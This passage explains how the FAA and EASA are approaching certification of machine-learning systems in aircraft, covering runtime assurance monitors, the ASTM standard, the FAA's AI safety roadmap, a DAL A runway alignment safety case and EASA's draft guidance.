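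An ASTM standard is not regulatory approval, though. In 2020, Cofer described the goal as for the FAA to agree that drones built to the standard could keep updating their complex function without recertification. The goal in the 2021 text is more modest, that updates should require as few changes as possible to the original approval. The FAA has taken part in the discussion. One of its employees co-wrote a paper with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind the revision, and Brat and Pai wrote recommendations on monitors, backups and their integration partly to inform the agency.

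The FAA has focused more on the problem of assuring machine learning than on how to solve it. Its machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, states that developers cannot rely on traditional design assurance for such systems. An earlier FAA research plan explains that existing software practices do not cover behaviour that a system derives from data. The agency's 2024 policy document, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports the agency's concern that a learning system could gradually lose the safety it had at the start. Testing before deployment cannot rule that out, so some assurance has to continue during operation.

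For now, the FAA works from individual applications and expects broader standards to follow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, examined runtime assurance and recommended new standards and certification processes for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues, develops a safety argument for a machine-learning system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. "DAL A" is the strictest level of design assurance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored this work, which suggests that it is at least willing to consider structured arguments where the usual checks on software do not fit.

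The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun with general rules instead. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

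A conference paper by EASA (2026) sets out the evidence the agency expects, including representative training data, robustness tests and monitoring after deployment. It doesn't mention runtime assurance by name, but it applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need to be qualified if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output unchecked. EASA has not extended this exemption to a neural network that flies an aircraft with a filter checking its commands.

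The paper also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Regulators should ask whether that person could realistically perform the assigned role when something goes wrong. Boeing judged this badly in its safety assessment of MCAS.
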